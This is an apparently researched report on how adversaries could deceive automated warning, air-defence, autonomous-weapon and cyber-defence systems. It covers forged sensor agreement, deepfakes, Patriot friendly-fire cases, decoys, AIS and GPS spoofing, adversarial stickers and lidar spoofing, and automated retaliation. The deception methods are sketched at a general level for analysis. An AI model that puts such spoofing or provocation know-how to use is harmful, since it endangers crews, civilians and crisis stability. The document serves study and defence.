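In the 1995 false alarm, the sensors worked properly and detected a real rocket. On 25 January, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and came into view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators, and the rocket was much larger than any they had detected from that site before.

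The warning system apparently generated an alarm, which reached a command centre in Moscow. How much further it went is disputed. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a preliminary command, to talk to his military leaders. According to Podvig, no disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed this, and some evidence suggests that somebody merely showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked the day after the launch. In no account did he send the preliminary command. It is also unclear which check ended the alarm, but the rocket was flying towards the North Pole, and further tracking would have shown that it was not heading for Russia. Norway later changed how it announces launches.

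### Did the checks work?

After the 1980 alarms, Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, accepted that another malfunction might someday cause a false alert. But he assured Carter that because people would read the data, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, makes a similar case, using a Senate committee's findings to reject the claim that the false warnings nearly led to war. In all four cases people stopped well short of a launch, and most of the steps they took, such as starting bombers' engines, were easy to reverse.

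The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. He treated the US alarms as normal accidents, in Perrow's sense, and argued that they could have gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if relations had been worse. He also thought that officials had learned too little, because they blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape instead of asking whether the system's design was at fault, and convinced themselves that the system was foolproof. Bruce Blair argued that safeguards had weakened after the late 1970s, when US planners adopted the option of launching missiles during an attack.

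The four safe outcomes help show what stopped these alarms, but they are too few to establish how reliably it would stop others. If each alarm had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, the probability of all four ending safely would still have been 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

Sagan's objection is also stronger against an adversary, who could time a false warning to coincide with a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

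Podvig attributes the Soviet record to a warning system so unreliable that its operators expected it to be wrong. A more dependable system would cause fewer false alarms, but its operators would be less used to doubting it, which would help anyone who falsified its data.

### What agreement between two sensors is worth

Agreement between independent sensors can be very strong evidence of an attack. To see how strong, and what a forger could do to that evidence, consider an example with invented figures. Suppose the chance of an attack at any given check is 1 in 100,000, and each of two sensors detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 out of 1,000 checks when there is no attack.

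In 100 million checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and one sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. When it sounds the alarm, the probability that an attack is under way is therefore

990 / (990 + 100,000) ≈ 1%.

If the other sensor then detects nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000. US commanders were in roughly this position when their screens showed an attack and other systems did not.

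If both sensors sound the alarm and their errors are independent, the result is very different. They both detect 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but they both give a false alarm in only about 100 of the 100 million checks. The probability of an attack is now

980 / (980 + 100) ≈ 91%.

Now suppose that someone can forge both signals together, and does so in 1 out of 10,000 checks. This adds about 10,000 false double alarms, and the probability becomes

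980 / (980 + 100 + 10,000) ≈ 9%.

The sensors are as accurate as before, but an officer who does not know about the forger will still think an attack is 91 per cent likely. Forged agreement between the sensors will be more convincing if they have a better reputation.

An officer who does suspect forgery might dismiss a real attack, because when both sensors sound the alarm, the officer gives it only a 9 per cent chance of being genuine. An enemy planning an attack could therefore benefit from a reputation for forging warnings without ever forging one. Even if forgery were as rare as attacks, at 1 in 100,000 checks, the probability of an attack given two alarms would be only about 47 per cent.

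A third source of evidence that the forger can't fake would restore most of the lost confidence in a warning. If it were as accurate as the other two and also reported an attack, the probability that the attack was real would rise to 99 per cent, even with forgeries in 1 out of 10,000 checks.

The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. Petrov already thought a surprise attack was very unlikely. If leaders in a crisis put the chance at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, a single alarm from the same sensor raises it to about 50 per cent. False warnings are therefore more dangerous when relations are bad.

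### How an enemy might cause a warning

The US accidents show that false data inside a warning network can cause an alarm without anyone feeding false signals to a satellite or radar. In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a 2018 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis warned that an intruder might plant such data on purpose. They argued that engineers developed many nuclear systems before they had to consider hostile software, and that leaders who relied on manipulated data could launch weapons by mistake. The paper surveys weaknesses and does not demonstrate an attack.

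An intruder who reproduced the June 1980 fault would probably have the same effect, with crews starting their engines and standing down once somebody checked the sensors. To get further, the intruder would have to forge matching satellite and radar data, which come from different equipment in different places. This is much harder than corrupting one message, so the example's figure of 1 in 10,000 overstates the forger's chances.

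A motive for causing a false alarm is also hard to find when only two countries are involved, because a state that made its enemy believe a nuclear attack was under way would invite retaliation. It is easier to imagine an intruder accidentally setting off an alarm while spying on a warning network or preparing to disable it in case of war, which would be inadvertent escalation.

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), were more concerned about hidden intrusions that disable nuclear command systems than about forged warnings. A state can deter an enemy by showing its missiles, but if it reveals that it has broken into the enemy's network, the enemy will repair the weakness. So the intruder keeps quiet, and the target enters a crisis believing that its forces still work. The intruder, believing that they don't, sees less reason to back down, and neither side knows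 how far the other will go. Two-sensor confirmation does not expose this deception, because the intrusion produces no warning to check.

An enemy could also cause a nuclear warning while fighting a conventional war. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) examines command and warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In the instruction that Hayes analysed, the same infrared satellites and ground stations support warning of nuclear attack on the United States and of short-range missile attack on its forces abroad. Some of the radars also serve missile defences. An enemy might attack this equipment only to help its conventional missiles get through, but the United States might wrongly conclude that the enemy was blinding it before a nuclear strike. Acton calls this danger misinterpreted warning. Losing one kind of sensor would also make later alarms harder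 to judge. In the example above, an alarm from the only remaining sensor would mean a 1 per cent chance of attack, and leaders would have no second sensor to raise that to 91 per cent or rule out an attack.

A third party that wanted to provoke a war between two nuclear powers, known as a catalytic war, would have the clearest motive to fake an attack. It would have to make the attack appear to come from the right country without being found out. The plan would fail if leaders waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating, because hacking cannot produce one. A group with a real bomb could cause an explosion, but Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even for a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. Communication between the two powers would also help prevent such a war. Dumbacher noted in December 2025 that Washington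 had a crisis hotline with Moscow but not with Beijing.

Both the attacker and the victim would have reasons to keep an attempted forgery secret, so the well-documented accidents are poor evidence of how often anyone has tried one.

### Deepfakes and the evidence around an alarm

Deepfakes, which are convincing fake or altered recordings, may be an easier way to mislead a leader than forged sensor data. US officials trying to verify a warning also look at foreign leaders' recent statements, the news and social media, and Dumbacher argues that deepfakes could contaminate this evidence. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another fake made people believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare full mobilisation. Dumbacher worries that after watching such a video,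 a US leader might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

In the earlier calculation, a deepfake changes how likely an attack seems before any sensor reports one. If a fake declaration of war raised that figure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, an attack would seem as likely as not after one ordinary false alarm. The forger could do this without entering a military network, but an alarm or a missile test would have to happen while people still believed the video. Dumbacher's examples deceived the public, which is easier than deceiving officials with access to secret intelligence. But she points out that leaders may trust what they see on their own phones more than an intelligence assessment.

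### AI in the US warning system

US warning systems already partly automate missile detection and tracking, while people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two publicly known projects that would use more AI. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that human analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Neither project would let software decide whether to launch, and the American and Chinese presidents have jointly affirmed that humans should control that decision.

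These tools could help because many past alarms came from technical faults. Software could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect readings that suggest a sensor is malfunctioning. If it cut false alarms in the earlier example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 without missing more attacks, a single alarm would mean a 9 per cent chance of attack instead of 1 per cent. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also thinks that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if people understand the risks better.

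Dumbacher opposes using AI in nuclear early warning, partly because there is so little data on real attacks to train it on. There has been no nuclear attack since 1945, so developers would have to train a system on missile tests, space tracking and simulated attacks. Nobody could be sure that the system would recognise a real attack or reject a new kind of false alarm. A filter that removes false tracks may also remove the track of a real missile that looks unusual.

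A software flaw could do the same damage as a forger if one AI model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, because its mistakes could produce two alarms that looked independent. If this happened in 1 out of 10,000 checks, the chance of a real attack when both alarms sounded would again be 9 per cent. Using separate software for each kind of sensor would preserve more of the benefit of having two.

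Human judgement might not make up for this. Dumbacher cites research which found that people with average familiarity with AI tend to defer to its output. Petrov was willing to overrule a new and unreliable system, but an officer whose software had been right for ten years would find that harder.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin also focus on the people who receive the information. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 2026, they warn that current AI could worsen human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (nuclear-news, 2026). That case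 involved ordinary military intelligence, but it makes the worry about human error more credible. The evidence for nuclear escalation itself is still hypothetical. An earlier article by Lin (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) works through imagined crises over Taiwan, North Korea and a NATO exercise.

Agahi expects AI to help analysts cope with the volume of data, while Slovic and Lin expect it to add to that volume. Both could happen, depending on how commanders use the time that faster analysis saves. They could use five extra minutes to call the other side's capital, or they could come to expect a decision five minutes sooner.

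Some of the military's AI tools are meant to predict missile launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* connects them to "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop missiles on the ground. One supplier, Rhombus Power, has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force for a decision-making platform. Its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That average is weak evidence of how well it would predict a nuclear launch, since a system can be accurate on common events and still fail on the rarest ones. Rhombus officials say its work can also calm a crisis, and that it helped do so between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others might have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

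A false prediction would be harder to expose than any of the four famous alarms. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the warnings on their screens against satellites and radars that should have detected any real missiles. If software predicts today that missiles will be launched tomorrow, those sensors will show nothing today, whether or not the prediction is right.

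## Deceiving the sensors of missile defences and autonomous weapons

An officer who receives a nuclear missile warning can usually wait for data from a second sensor, but the crew of an air-defence battery may have about a minute before the incoming object arrives. Computers therefore carry out more of the steps, sometimes including firing the weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Both shootings began with false information. Nobody had supplied it to deceive the batteries, but an adversary could try to supply similar information on purpose.

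### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot combines a radar, computers and missile launchers to defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of studying the system as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and crews were initially instructed not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after 1991, when batteries used it against Iraqi Scud missiles.

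The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as the aircraft began to descend.

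The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming at them. They challenged it, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The target was actually an aircraft, and their missile killed both airmen aboard instantly.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

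Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. Early in April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the system. The officer directing several batteries told them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. As Hawley explains, the interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams in the Tornado and Nathan White in the F/A-18.

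### What the inquiries found

US Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to its failed transponder. It found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Of the eight contributory factors the British board listed, five concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures, and only one concerned the Tornado's equipment.

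A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also criticised a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft.

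Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two coalition aircraft, so 18 per cent of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which means the batteries shot down only about one for every 20,000 flights. As with nuclear warnings, even a low error rate can make false targets a large share of engagements when real targets are rare. If an adversary had raised the error rate to one in 2,000, the batteries would have engaged about 20 friendly aircraft, more than twice the number of Iraqi missiles.

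After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, banned batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thinks the ban took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. An adversary might want to provoke such a ban, since causing two mistakes could be easier than defeating the defences. There is no sign that Iraq planned this.

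The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley supports better training but doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that is nearly always right. A general asked him how to keep a crew alert through almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if the rules require human control.

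### Decoys

The two accidents show that a battery may fire because a friendly aircraft resembles a missile, or because a false track appears on the screen. Scharre's warning that opponents would look for such flaws applies to both. The oldest way to exploit them is with a decoy, a cheap object that resembles a target on a sensor.

On 9 June 1982, Israel sent unmanned decoys towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrians switched on their radars and fired, which revealed their positions and used up missiles. Israeli forces then destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries, by the usual count. The decoys worked on human crews, so this kind of deception does not require automation, though automation makes the response more predictable.

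Decoys can also succeed by using up the defence's interceptors. Suppose a battery has 16 interceptors and fires two at each target, so it can engage eight targets. It would engage both of two real missiles that arrived alone, but if they arrived with 38 decoys that it could not tell apart from them, it would engage only eight of the 40 objects, and each real missile would have a 20 per cent chance of being among those eight.

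Patriot's success against all nine missiles in 2003 is weak evidence of how it would cope with decoys. The Defense Science Board noted that the missiles Iraq fired in 2003 did not break up in flight, unlike the Scuds of 1991. Pieces of a broken missile can confuse a radar in much the same way as decoys.

Decoys can also have political effects. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and many of those recovered were Gerberas, cheap drones that Russia often uses as decoys against Ukraine. NATO fighters shot down a few of them, and Poland requested formal consultations with its allies. Russia denied intending to attack targets in Poland. The response was much more expensive than the drones, but people controlled it, and it went no further than consultations and stronger air defences.

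### Counterfeit positions and identities

An adversary can spoof a receiver by imitating a signal, instead of using a decoy to imitate an object. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions and supplies data to public tracking websites. AIS was not designed to verify that a broadcast is genuine.

In 2021, Bjorn Bergman, an analyst working with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, identified false AIS tracks for about 100 warships from the United States, Russia and several European countries. That June, false tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, Russia's main naval base on the Black Sea. Webcams showed both ships still in port at Odesa.

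A few days later, HMS Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, but Britain denied that anyone had fired at the ship. There is no evidence that the false track influenced this encounter, and nobody has established who created it. Navies also have radar, aircraft and satellites, so AIS alone would be a poor reason to fire. The false tracks would be more dangerous if software combined AIS with other data and showed a commander only the result, or if a government used them to persuade the public that a foreign warship had trespassed.

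Satellite navigation has a similar weakness because its signals are faint by the time they reach the ground. A stronger transmitter can jam them, leaving the receiver without a position, or spoof them, making it calculate a wrong one. The International Air Transport Association reported that aircraft lost GPS signals over three times as often in 2024 as in 2021. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the maritime data company Windward estimated that interference was affecting nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Gulf. Two tankers collided near the Strait of Hormuz that month, but the United Arab Emirates attributed the accident to a navigational misjudgement by one of them, so it is not clear evidence that interference causes collisions.

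A false position could undermine a geographic limit on an autonomous weapon. A drone ordered to attack only inside a certain area might leave it while its navigation system still placed it well inside. Designers can have drones check satellite navigation against other evidence. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a March 2026 study by Dominika Kunertova, describes drones that match camera pictures of the ground with stored satellite images. This reduces their dependence on GPS but makes them rely more on their ability to interpret pictures.

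### Adversarial inputs to image recognition

Machine-learning systems can misread images that would not confuse a person. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier misread the sign in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car.

Cruder tricks have also fooled military systems. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test by the US research agency DARPA in which eight Marines tried to approach a camera system trained to detect people. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a small tree. All eight got through, because the system's training data showed people walking and contained no examples of these tricks.

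More recent experiments have moved closer to real conditions than earlier ones, which mostly used slower cars and shorter distances. Sato and colleagues (2025) tested deception of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, on a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. They directed other laser pulses at the sensor, which hid an obstacle from it in at least 96 per cent of attempts and worked from as far as 110 metres away. The Atlantic Council cites this work as evidence that false signals can make autonomous systems respond inappropriately.

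Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) got a less alarming result when they tried published attacks on traffic-sign recognition against commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most worked much less often than the original research had suggested. One reason was that many cars remember a sign once they have recognised it, so an attacker has to fool the car continuously.

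Memory helps because the car may recognise the sign in at least one of several frames. If an attack fools 85 per cent of frames and the errors are independent, the chance of fooling ten frames in a row is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent, so the car has about an 80 per cent chance of recognising the sign at least once. In reality, the same stickers are in every frame, so the errors are not independent and the benefit is smaller.

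None of these tests involved an armed system, and most made something disappear or look like something else. Hiding helps an army attack without being seen, but an adversary who wants to trigger a weapon into firing must make it detect a threat that isn't there. The experts Kunertova consulted named blinding sensors among the most likely attacks on military AI, along with misinformation, damage to undersea cables and espionage against suppliers. If they are right, attacks meant to hide something will be more common than attempts to trigger a weapon, although some weapons may treat a blinded sensor as a sign of attack.

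### Tricking a weapon into firing first

Provocation could still be attractive in a crisis, when each side wants the other to be responsible for starting the war. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), considers an adversary or third party that feeds an autonomous weapon information designed to make it fire first. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radar signals and dives onto their source without a person approving the target. The Palestinian group Hamas has fired rockets from places such as schools and hospitals, which may strengthen Israel's claim to be acting in self-defence when it responds. Leys suggests that Hamas could instead put a targeting radar on a school and let a Harpy attack it, so that Israel would have fired the first shot and hit a school.

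In this example, the Harpy's sensor would correctly detect a radar on the roof. The deception would work because the drone could not detect the school or the reason somebody had put the radar there. More accurate radar detection would not help, because the drone would need other information about the site, or a person who had it.

Leys discusses the law on starting wars, which generally allows a state to use force without United Nations approval only in self-defence. A government whose people have just died in an unprovoked attack has a much better claim to self-defence than one that attacks first. The adversary could therefore use the tricked weapon's shot as a pretext for an attack it had already planned. Leys also argues that people who believe they are victims of unlawful violence are more willing to support a war, so the pretext could win public support even if lawyers rejected it.

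Governments have invented pretexts for war without autonomous weapons. In 1939, Germany staged a Polish attack on one of its own radio stations the night before it invaded Poland. Tricking an autonomous weapon into firing would make a pretext more authentic, because the wreckage, radar records and victims would all be real, and the weapon's owner could not truthfully deny having fired. To escape blame, the owner would have to prove the deception, perhaps by revealing how the weapon chooses its targets.

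The plan also has weaknesses. The adversary must know how the weapon will respond, must get it to attack something whose destruction will cause outrage, and must usually sacrifice its own people. If anyone discovers the trick, the pretext will backfire. Leys writes that Patriot batteries mistook allied jets for hostile targets on three occasions, but the Defense Science Board counted only two shootings by Patriots. In the third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

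*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) points out that making a weapon less predictable is only a partial defence against an enemy exploiting it, because its owners may then be unable to explain what it has done. In one of its hypothetical crises, a US drone attacks a Chinese air-defence radar that it has classified as hostile. The fighting destroys both machines and the records that might have explained the attack, each side accuses the other, and a war follows.

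The same uncertainty can also prevent a war. In another scenario, a Russian battery near Syria shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Russia says that its targeting software may have malfunctioned. Because nobody can check this claim, the United States, which does not want to fight Russia on Turkey's behalf, can treat the shot as an accident and look for a diplomatic solution. The two scenarios differ mainly in what each government wants to believe. Leys accepts that leaders might still retaliate to protect their credibility.

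### From one wrong shot to a wider conflict

For a deception to start a war, several things have to happen in sequence. Some of them have happened separately.

| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| An automated air-defence system misidentifies an aircraft and shoots it down | Yes, in 2003 |
| An adversary deliberately provokes air defences into firing | Yes, in 1982, with human crews |
| A mistaken shot kills people from a country that is not an enemy | Yes, in 2018 and 2020 |
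| An adversary tricks an autonomous weapon into killing the wrong people | No publicly confirmed case |
| The victims' government mistakes the shot for a deliberate attack and goes to war | Conjecture |
| Autonomous weapons on both sides respond to each other before people can stop them | Conjecture |

In September 2018, a Syrian battery aiming at Israeli jets shot down a Russian reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 15 people on board. Russia accused the Israeli pilots of using its aircraft as cover, which Israel denied. If Russia was right, the pilots exploited the battery's inability to tell the aircraft apart, though not necessarily to get the Russians killed. Russia responded by sending Syria better air defences. In January 2020, an Iranian unit expecting American retaliation shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on it. Iran admitted this three days later,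 and the countries whose citizens had died pursued Iran through diplomacy and the courts.

Neither mistake led to a war, but Russia was Syria's ally, and Ukraine had no reason to want a fight with Iran. Restraint would be harder after a similar mistake between two states that already expected to fight. The last step in the table is a "flash war", the military equivalent of the Flash Crash. Leys acknowledged in 2020 that there was no known case of one.

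Researchers have used games to study the later steps because there are no real cases of them. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a wargame that the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran to examine how autonomous systems might affect deterrence. It was set in East Asia in the near future, with the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas as the main actors. Players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and could decide how much independence to give the machines.

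Some players gave their weapons more independence to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting an opponent's signals, especially signals that it wanted to de-escalate. For example, a program might register that an opposing ship had fired without recognising, as a pilot might, that it had missed on purpose.

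This was a single game with an invented scenario and invented technology, so it shows that people can imagine such an escalation and play it out, but not how often it would happen. The designers' assumptions about how the machines would behave influenced the outcome. The players did not replay the crisis without autonomous weapons, so human commanders might have escalated too. The game also did not test whether an adversary could deceive a sensor. Its most useful result may be that players used autonomy as a signal, which suggests that governments could hand control to their weapons when an adversary has most reason to trick them.

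### Does AI change anything?

The Atlantic Council takes a calmer view of military AI. Kunertova argues that it creates no fundamentally new vulnerabilities compared with existing cyber risks, although interference will matter more as armed forces come to depend on it. She also argues that escalation depends on an attack's target, the physical damage and the casualties, not on whether the attacker used AI. The study drew on desk research, interviews and a closed workshop in Washington, where experts discussed a fast, AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region.

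The experts mostly preferred to begin with diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming. Conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons came next. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics the least likely response and the most escalatory. They also thought the presence of enemy troops nearby would be more escalatory than an AI-controlled swarm. Kunertova cites earlier research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, who found that attacks on large drones were less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. If autonomous weapons replace pilots, some mistakes will therefore destroy only machines, and a government can more easily overlook them.

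Decoys and false signals are older than AI, and people make terrible identification mistakes without it. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members ejected safely, Ryan reported in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Early suspicion fell on a Patriot battery, but a preliminary investigation suggested that a Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. If that is correct, one person shot down more friendly aircraft in a single incident than Patriot batteries did during the 2003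 invasion of Iraq.

The comparison with cyber risks is less convincing for sensors. An adversary can put a radar on a roof or stickers on a sign without breaking into a computer, so the careful computer security that Kunertova recommends would not prevent this. But her study also recommends using several kinds of early-warning system and constantly looking for evidence of deception.

The workshop's result about escalation is also limited, because the experts knew that an attack was under way and had to choose a response. A government whose aircraft has just been shot down may not know whether it was an attack, an accident or a trick by somebody else. Kunertova writes that complex AI systems can make it hard to distinguish foreign interference from an ordinary failure, and that their speed, autonomy and opacity can make inadvertent escalation more likely. *AI international security* (2023),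 from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), similarly warns that AI systems that are not robust enough can malfunction and lead states to miscalculate.

Kunertova and Leys disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A tricked weapon that kills people has effects on the ground, and Kunertova's theory predicts that those deaths could cause escalation. The remaining dispute is over whether AI makes such shots more common, and whether governments respond differently when nobody can explain why a machine fired.

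A better wargame could help answer the second question. Several groups of players would face the same shootdown with the same number of deaths. Some groups would be told that a person had fired by mistake, others that a machine had, and others that the cause was unknown. If all the groups retaliated about equally often, that would support Kunertova's view that the damage matters more than the technology. If the players who did not know the cause retaliated more often, that would support Leys's concern about unexplained first shots. Another version could include a player who secretly tries to provoke the machines, which neither the RAND game nor the Baltic workshop was designed to test.

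Answering the first question requires records from real operations. Armed forces would have to publish how often their systems misidentify friendly or civilian objects in automatic and semi-automatic modes, and how many such objects were nearby, because the Patriot figures mean little without the 41,000 sorties. They would also have to let independent teams try to deceive complete systems, with all their sensors and crews, under realistic time limits. An attack that works on a single camera but fails against the whole system would support Kunertova. Armed forces have good reason to keep such results secret, because an enemy could use a published list of successful deceptions.

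## Provoking automated cyber defences and AI agents into overreacting

Anyone on the internet can send data to a computer network's defences, which makes them easier to reach than a missile battery, where an adversary has to put something in front of the sensors. Network defences also act faster than a person can follow. The damage an adversary can do by provoking them depends mainly on what actions the defences are permitted to take.

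### Blocking, isolation and retaliation

Automated blocking discards suspicious data before it reaches its destination. Automated isolation disconnects some of the defender's own computers, so that an intruder who has broken into one cannot move on to others. Automated retaliation attacks the computer the suspicious data seems to come from.

When the software makes a mistake, these responses hurt different people. Blocking harmless data at the firewall does little damage, and the defender can end it by lifting the block. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), said in an interview published by PBS that blocking an attack this way does "no harm". That understates the risk, because his own example of harmless data that software might mistake for an attack was a diagnostic message from a hospital, and somebody may be waiting for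 it.

An adversary can shut down a service with little effort by tricking an automated defence into isolating it. Many websites, for example, lock an account after several wrong passwords, so a stranger who knows the username can lock out its owner. In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly describe "self-healing" networks that cut off a compromised section and repair it without human help. They cite a finding that such systems cut repair time by almost 78.5 per cent, but warn of cascading failures if an adversary manipulates the software or if the software overreacts to something harmless.

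An adversary can erase that saving by deliberately provoking the system. Suppose a company suffers four real intrusions a year, each of which used to take ten hours to repair and now takes a little over two. The company saves about 31 hours a year. If each false alarm also takes a section offline for about two hours, an adversary who causes 15 of them a year cancels the saving.

Automated retaliation can hurt somebody outside the defender's network, perhaps in another country, who may then hit back.

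### What Snowden said about MonsterMind

In August 2014, Wired published an interview in which Snowden described an NSA programme called MonsterMind. Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes the main passage, by the journalist James Bamford. The software would look for internet traffic patterns that indicated a foreign attack and block it from entering the country. Older programs had done this for decades, but MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

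Very little of this is confirmed. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, Snowden said MonsterMind was "in the works", and the NSA declined to comment on the details. Zetter (2014), in *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, wrote that it was unclear whether MonsterMind existed. It might have been the same as Plan X, a $110 million DARPA research programme that aimed to map the whole internet and launch very fast attacks from prewritten scenarios.

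The reports also disagree about automated retaliation, which matters most. In Zetter's version, MonsterMind "could one day" be designed to return fire, and Snowden did not specify whether a counterattack would disable the attacking computer or only the malicious software on it. SecurityWeek reported that a leaked document showed the NSA developing the tool, whereas the Christian Science Monitor described the evidence as interviews with Snowden. When Bamford raised the possibility of automated return fire on camera, Snowden declined to respond to that part of the question and talked only about the dangers. The NSA plausibly wanted to extend its automated blocking, since the government already had network sensors that looked for attacks on its own systems, but the claim about automated retaliation depends on Snowden's word.

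His objection does not depend on whether the programme existed. He imagined a system that detects what looks like an Iranian attack on an American bank and responds by attacking the source. The supposed attack might be an innocent message, or it might come from a lone hacker using a government office's computers or a Chinese hacker who had broken into a computer in Iran. In the Wired interview, he gave the example of someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, so that the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital".

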